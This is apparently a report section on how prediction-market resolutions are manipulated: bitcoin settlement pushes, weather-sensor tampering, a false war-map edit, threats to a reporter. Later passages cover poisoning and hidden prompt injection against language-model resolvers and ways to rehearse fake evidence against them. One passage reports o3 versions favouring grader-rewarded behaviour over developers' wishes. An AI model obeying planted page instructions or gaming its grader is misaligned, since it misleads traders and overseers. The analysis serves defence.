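The most direct attack is to change the fact that determines the answer. This is hard with an election but easier with an asset price, which a large enough order can move for a few seconds. Polymarket launched a five-minute bitcoin contract on February 12, 2026. Like Polymarket's other short-term up-or-down markets, it uses Chainlink's data to compare the price at the start with the price at the end.

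In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for signs that traders were pushing the price just before the deadline. They compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window was about 50% larger after the launch. In the roughly 6% of contracts still close to even odds, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the rest.

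Traders exchanged about 105,000 shares in the median contract, while $3.15 million of bitcoin changed hands on Binance in the same five minutes. But a manipulator doesn't have to match that volume. Half of the windows ended within 0.066% of the starting price, or $66 if bitcoin is at $100,000, so moving the price slightly at the end can change how the contract resolves.

Dai and colleagues labelled as manipulated the tenth of contracts (1,613 of 16,073) whose trading in the final ten seconds was most lopsided compared with earlier trading in the same window. When late trading in these contracts went against a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in the other contracts.

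The study attributes $8.2 million in profits over two months to 821 of the 243,155 wallets (blockchain accounts) that traded the contract. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same contracts. These totals need some caution because the study counted a wallet as a manipulator only if it had made at least $2,000 in the manipulated contracts. That rule guarantees that the group shows a profit, and some of its members may just have been lucky.

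Real news in the last ten seconds could also explain the overturned favourites, since it too would cause heavy trading. A price move with no news behind it should reverse quickly. Prices reversed only partly within ten seconds, by about a quarter of the move in the near-even contracts and a tenth in the others.

The best evidence of manipulation is what happened when Polymarket changed the rule. In August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price. Since August 14, the average has covered 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. Traders reacting to real news had no reason to behave differently on Binance, yet the extra late trading in near-even contracts disappeared. Late pushes against 90% favourites succeeded 27% of the time in the 79 days before the switch and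 2.5% of the time afterwards, about the same as the 2.0% for contracts without a push.

Manipulators' profits also fell. The 921 wallets that met the study's definition of a manipulator before the switch had made $7.4 million in manipulated contracts, but only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the researchers had picked these wallets for their earlier profits.

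Dai and colleagues also recommend longer contracts. In their model, more trading before the deadline moves the price further from its starting value, so a single push is less likely to decide the outcome. If bitcoin moves like a random walk, typical moves grow with the square root of time, and bitcoin ends a fifteen-minute contract very close to its starting price about 58% as often as a five-minute one ($1/\sqrt{3}$). Before Polymarket launched five-minute contracts, the late imbalance on Binance rose by only 7% for fifteen-minute ones. Square-root scaling alone doesn't account for so small a rise, and traders may not yet have worked out the technique.

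Both remedies make an attack more expensive but not impossible. A trader can push the price for the whole minute instead of ten seconds, although the study found little sign of this by the end of October. Adding more exchanges would help less. Chainlink already combines prices from many exchanges, but traders who profit from price gaps keep those prices close together, so pushing the price on one exchange also moves it on the others.

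A human resolver would have paid the same people, because the recorded price was real and the rule was clear. But no human team could comfortably settle 288 bitcoin contracts a day. Automation made such short contracts practical, and their short duration made them easy to manipulate.

### Tampering with a sensor

Polymarket resolved its contracts on Paris's daily high temperature using readings from a single weather station, at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of April 6, 2026, the station recorded 22°C after an afternoon average of 18°C. On April 15, its reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Bettors staked about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, with more than double the usual volume on each day.

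*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first spike and $20,000 on the second. France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint about tampering. The cause of the spikes was still unconfirmed in late April.

A daily maximum is a poor choice for a bet because one false reading can decide it. A false rise of 5°C lasting 12 minutes adds only about 0.04°C to the day's average. A comparison with nearby stations would also have revealed the tampering, since none of them recorded a similar jump, according to the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea*. Polymarket instead moved its Paris contracts to another single station, at Le Bourget airport, and did not reverse the payouts.

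*Ta Nea* reports that the maximum French penalty for this kind of tampering is seven years in prison and a €300,000 fine. The fine is far larger than the reported winnings, but the penalty deters only people who expect to be caught.

Members of a French weather association noticed the first spike the same evening. A human resolver could have read their posts, while a script would have taken the day's highest value. But the human would still have needed a rule that allowed them to reject an official reading. Taking official readings literally makes data questions easy to automate, but without such a rule it also means accepting tampered readings.

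### Editing the map

In November 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. The market used the online front-line map of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, to resolve the question. Someone edited the map to show a Russian advance to a key intersection, although there was no sign of one on the ground. The market paid out, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map.

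Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that traders had put $1.3 million into the market and that some stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%. A return that large means they had paid about 0.3 cents per share. ISW (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised, but did not mention betting or identify the editor. ISW removed a researcher's name from its website the following day. Neither account shows that the person who edited the map had bet on the market.

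The time of the edit is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false capture just before 10:48 UTC on November 15. ISW dates the edit to the night of November 15–16 in Washington, at least half a day later. A resolver that saved a dated copy of the map at each check could have settled which account is right.

Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21* reproduces the rules of a companion market with a November 21 deadline. Once Russia had captured the intersection, losing it again would not count, and the resolver could use a rival map only if ISW's was unavailable. Under such rules, a false edit to ISW's map that showed Russia taking the intersection would count as a permanent capture, even if the edit lasted only one night and a rival map showed no advance.

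Requiring the two maps to agree would have made the attack harder, but honest mapmakers often disagree about a moving front line, so more markets would have no clear answer. ISW now posts a note on the map when the day's changes are final. A resolver that waited for the note would ignore an overnight edit like this one, but would still accept a false change that had passed ISW's normal review. ISW "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting, so traders can't expect it to design its procedures for their benefit.

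Human resolution through UMA's oracle, which Polymarket normally uses for such markets, did not protect against this. If the outcome depends on the map under the resolution criteria, a person who applies them literally reaches the same wrong answer as a script.

### Threatening the reporter

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Traders on Polymarket had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules did not count intercepted missiles as strikes. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people who had apparently bet on NO pressed him to write that the missile had been intercepted. One of them offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change his report.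 Another threatened Fabian's life and wrote of losing $900,000. Fabian left his report unchanged and went to the police, and Polymarket banned the accounts involved.

Someone also circulated a screenshot of a fake email in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction. A human resolver could have asked him whether he wrote it, but a language model that searches the web may find only the screenshot and posts repeating it.

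Andrew Hall favors a fixed language-model judge partly because nobody can bribe it. But the people who supply its evidence can still be bribed or threatened, and they never agreed to settle bets. In an article for a16z crypto, Hall argues that planting stories would be expensive with major outlets but might work with smaller ones, and he recommends using several varied sources.

Several articles can rest on a single source. Within two days of Fabian's report, one of the people pressing him complained that an Indian business site had already quoted it. A resolver that counted both articles would have relied on the same reporter twice. To corrupt a real consensus, an attacker has to influence several people who gathered the facts separately, but many small events have only one reporter.

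### Planted pages and hidden instructions

An attacker can mislead a language-model resolver without altering any official source, by publishing a new page for it to find. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a test that added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 cases. The attack succeeded 90.5% of the time against the most vulnerable system. False claims that were hard to verify did the most damage.

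An attacker may be able to post false information on an existing website instead of building a new one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that research agents repeatedly used the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where users write the content. In a simulated poisoning of an entire Reddit forum, agents cited the planted material 30% to 53% of the time, although it made up only 0.5% to 4% of what they retrieved. The attacker didn't need to know the user's question or the agent's searches, and simple anomaly detection did not reliably catch the attack. These are citation rates rather than error rates, because an agent can cite a page without believing it.

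*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents with 5,933 items that models had consistently classified as misleading when checking each one separately. The agents could still adopt the items' false conclusions in their final reports. A resolver might therefore benefit from checking each source separately before reaching a verdict. However, an attacker would use items that models fail to recognise as misleading, and the study excluded those.

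None of these experiments tested a language model resolving a forecasting question, and Kota's tests included no planted evidence. The closest work concerns forecasters. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes ordinary-looking news articles that never mention the market. The attacker can't see or change the forecasting system, but could profit even from moving its forecast by 0.2. Small shifts matter less when a resolver answers YES or NO, because the attacker gains only if the verdict changes.

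Resolvers could be safer or more vulnerable than the agents in these tests. If the criteria accept only one official website, a planted news article should have no effect. But if they accept "credible reporting", an attacker can read the exact question and deadline weeks in advance and write a page tailored to them.

Using several models gives little protection if they all read the same page, as Kota's three models did. Separate searches help only if the attack usually fails against each model. Suppose planted pages mislead three models independently. If each model is misled 10% of the time, the majority answer is wrong about 3% of the time. If each is misled 90.5% of the time, as in the worst SafeSearch result, the majority answer is wrong about 97% of the time.

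A page can also contain instructions meant for the model, which researchers call *prompt injection*. The model may follow these instructions instead of treating the page only as evidence. *Security of Deep Research Agents* cites a large survey of real web pages that found most such text to be invisible to human readers. It also notes that dishonest sites have long shown search engines different pages from the ones people see. Automation adds this risk because human resolvers don't obey text they can't see.

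Limiting the resolver to a list of approved sites reduces the opportunities for both kinds of attack. However, those sites may not cover an obscure event, and a resolver that finds nothing tends to answer NO. Saving every page the model reads would let traders look for planted text afterwards.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders submit the evidence that resolves it. A trader could mislead the resolver without lying, by submitting one true document and withholding another. To limit the gain from doing this, the market adjusts its payouts as the quality of the evidence improves. The design is meant for evaluating language models, where people can collect many test results, but a question such as whether a missile was intercepted may have only one decisive document.

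### A public resolver or a secret one

Hall wants traders to be able to inspect the whole resolver before they bet, but publishing it also lets attackers test fake evidence on it in advance. Suppose a fake article has a 2% chance of fooling the model. An attacker with only one untested draft will probably fail, but one who can run the same model privately can try 100 independent drafts and has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. Software that makes the model's output exactly repeatable helps auditors, but it also makes these private tests more reliable.

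Rehearsal has limits, because the attacker doesn't know which other articles the model will find when it resolves the question. Keeping the model and prompt secret would make rehearsal harder. But then traders couldn't check whether the operator had used the promised model or changed the prompt after seeing the bets, and employees who knew the prompt would have an advantage. Outsiders would also gradually learn how the model decides by studying its verdicts.

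A platform could publish a list of several models and pick one at random after trading closes. Traders could test them all, and an attacker would have to fool most of them to be confident of success. Random selection would work well if the models had different weaknesses, but those in Kota's study often failed on the same questions.

Benchmark organisers have an easier choice because nobody has to decide beforehand whether to bet on the resolver's verdicts. They can keep the resolver secret until it has finished, then publish the prompt, sources and verdicts.

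### Using the market against the resolver

UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot rejects an answer that the market price strongly contradicts, which gives traders some influence over the verdict. This check can stop planted evidence. If a fake article leads the bot to answer YES while YES shares trade at 5 cents, the bot rejects the answer. An attacker would first have to push the price above 15 cents, which may be cheap in a market with little trading. The shares bought to do this would also pay $1 each if the attack succeeded.

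A trader could also push the price the other way to block a correct answer. This is less attractive because it only delays the correct answer, and the shares the trader bought become worthless once that answer is accepted. In UMA's 2025 design, people could ignore the bot.

Kota warns that traders could also exploit inconsistent resolutions of linked contracts. In Kota's data, 486 markets had more than one contract, such as separate contracts on whether each of several companies would go public. The voting system resolved some contracts correctly and others incorrectly in 67 of these markets, even though it used the same evidence for each. After debate, this happened in 90 markets.

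A resolver's right and wrong answers sometimes contradict each other, and traders could profit from some of these contradictions. Suppose only one of two candidates can win, and their YES shares cost 60 and 40 cents. A trader who expects the resolver to accept both claims can buy one share of each for $1 and collect $2 if it does. A person who resolved the whole race at once would be unlikely to declare two winners.

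A program can avoid this too by identifying the winner once and using code to settle all the linked contracts. The verdicts would then be consistent, but one mistake would make several of them wrong.

### Training a forecaster on the resolver's verdicts

A model can learn a resolver's weaknesses without anyone intending an attack. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded.

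When developers train a forecasting model on automated verdicts, they reward it for matching the resolver's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The model normally can't change a verdict, but it could learn to predict the resolver's mistakes. The o3 experiment makes this plausible but did not involve forecasting, and no published experiment appears to have measured the effect in forecasting models. A forecaster could influence the verdict only if its own writing reached the resolver, for example if it published its reasoning online and the resolver's search later found the page.

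Developers could check for the problem by scoring the same forecasts against both automated and human verdicts. Suppose training improves a model's Brier score by 0.010 on the automated verdicts but by only 0.004 on the human ones. The larger gain on the automated verdicts would suggest that the model had learned to predict the resolver's errors as well as real outcomes. Developers would have to leave the questions used for this check out of the training data. Resolving 500 of them by hand would take about 108 hours at 13 minutes each. If the resolver was wrong 5% of the time, only about 25 questions would be informative, because the automated and human verdicts would agree on the rest.

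### Money and reputation

A single false verdict in a market can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. In a benchmark, it is worth very little. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and one forecaster gives an event a probability 20 percentage points higher than another does. Changing the outcome from NO to YES shifts the gap between their Brier scores by:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{500} = 0.0008$$

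Closing a gap of 0.004 would take five such changes. A developer benefits from a higher rank, but tampering with five sources is risky. Learning the resolver's habits is easier, and the developer might do it without noticing.

Benchmarks that copy a platform's resolutions, as ForecastBench does for market questions, can still copy manipulated ones. If ForecastBench had included the Myrnohrad market, a forecaster who sensibly gave the capture a 1% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.98, almost the worst possible. The organisers could have corrected that score later, but Polymarket had already paid the winners.

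### Which defence stops which attack

The table shows how far four defences would help against the attacks in this section.

| Attack | Several sources | Waiting a day | Averaging over time | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the bitcoin price | Little help, because exchange prices move together | No help, because the price is already fixed | Largely stopped the late pushes | No help under a literal rule |
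| Tampering with a weather sensor | Nearby stations would expose it | Helps if the rules allow a correction | A daily average would barely move | Helps if the rules allow a correction |
| Editing a map | A rival map might expose it | Would have caught the Myrnohrad edit | Requiring several days of control would help | Helps if the rules allow other evidence |
| Planting an article | Helps if the sources are independent | Gives others time to expose it | No help if the page stays online | Helps if the reviewer checks its origin |

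Waiting to resolve a question helps only if the rules specify how to handle corrections. A rule that accepted corrections for a day would have undone the Myrnohrad edit, but it would also have given the people threatening Fabian a reason to continue for another day. With a fixed cutoff, everyone at least knows when pressure can no longer change the resolution, and a platform could require the source to explain any late change.

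Disputes work better against planted pages if the platform publishes the resolver's sources before it pays out, so that the losing traders can check them. In a small market, though, the bond required to file a dispute may still deter everyone.

Human review can catch manipulation only if the right cases are sent to it. Kota's escalation rule would miss a fake article that convinced all the models. A platform could also review any verdict in favor of a side that was priced below 5 cents shortly before the verdict. If prices are accurate, fewer than 5% of markets would need this review. The Myrnohrad market would have been one of them. An attacker could avoid review by raising the price first, but buying shares at higher prices would reduce the profit and might attract attention.
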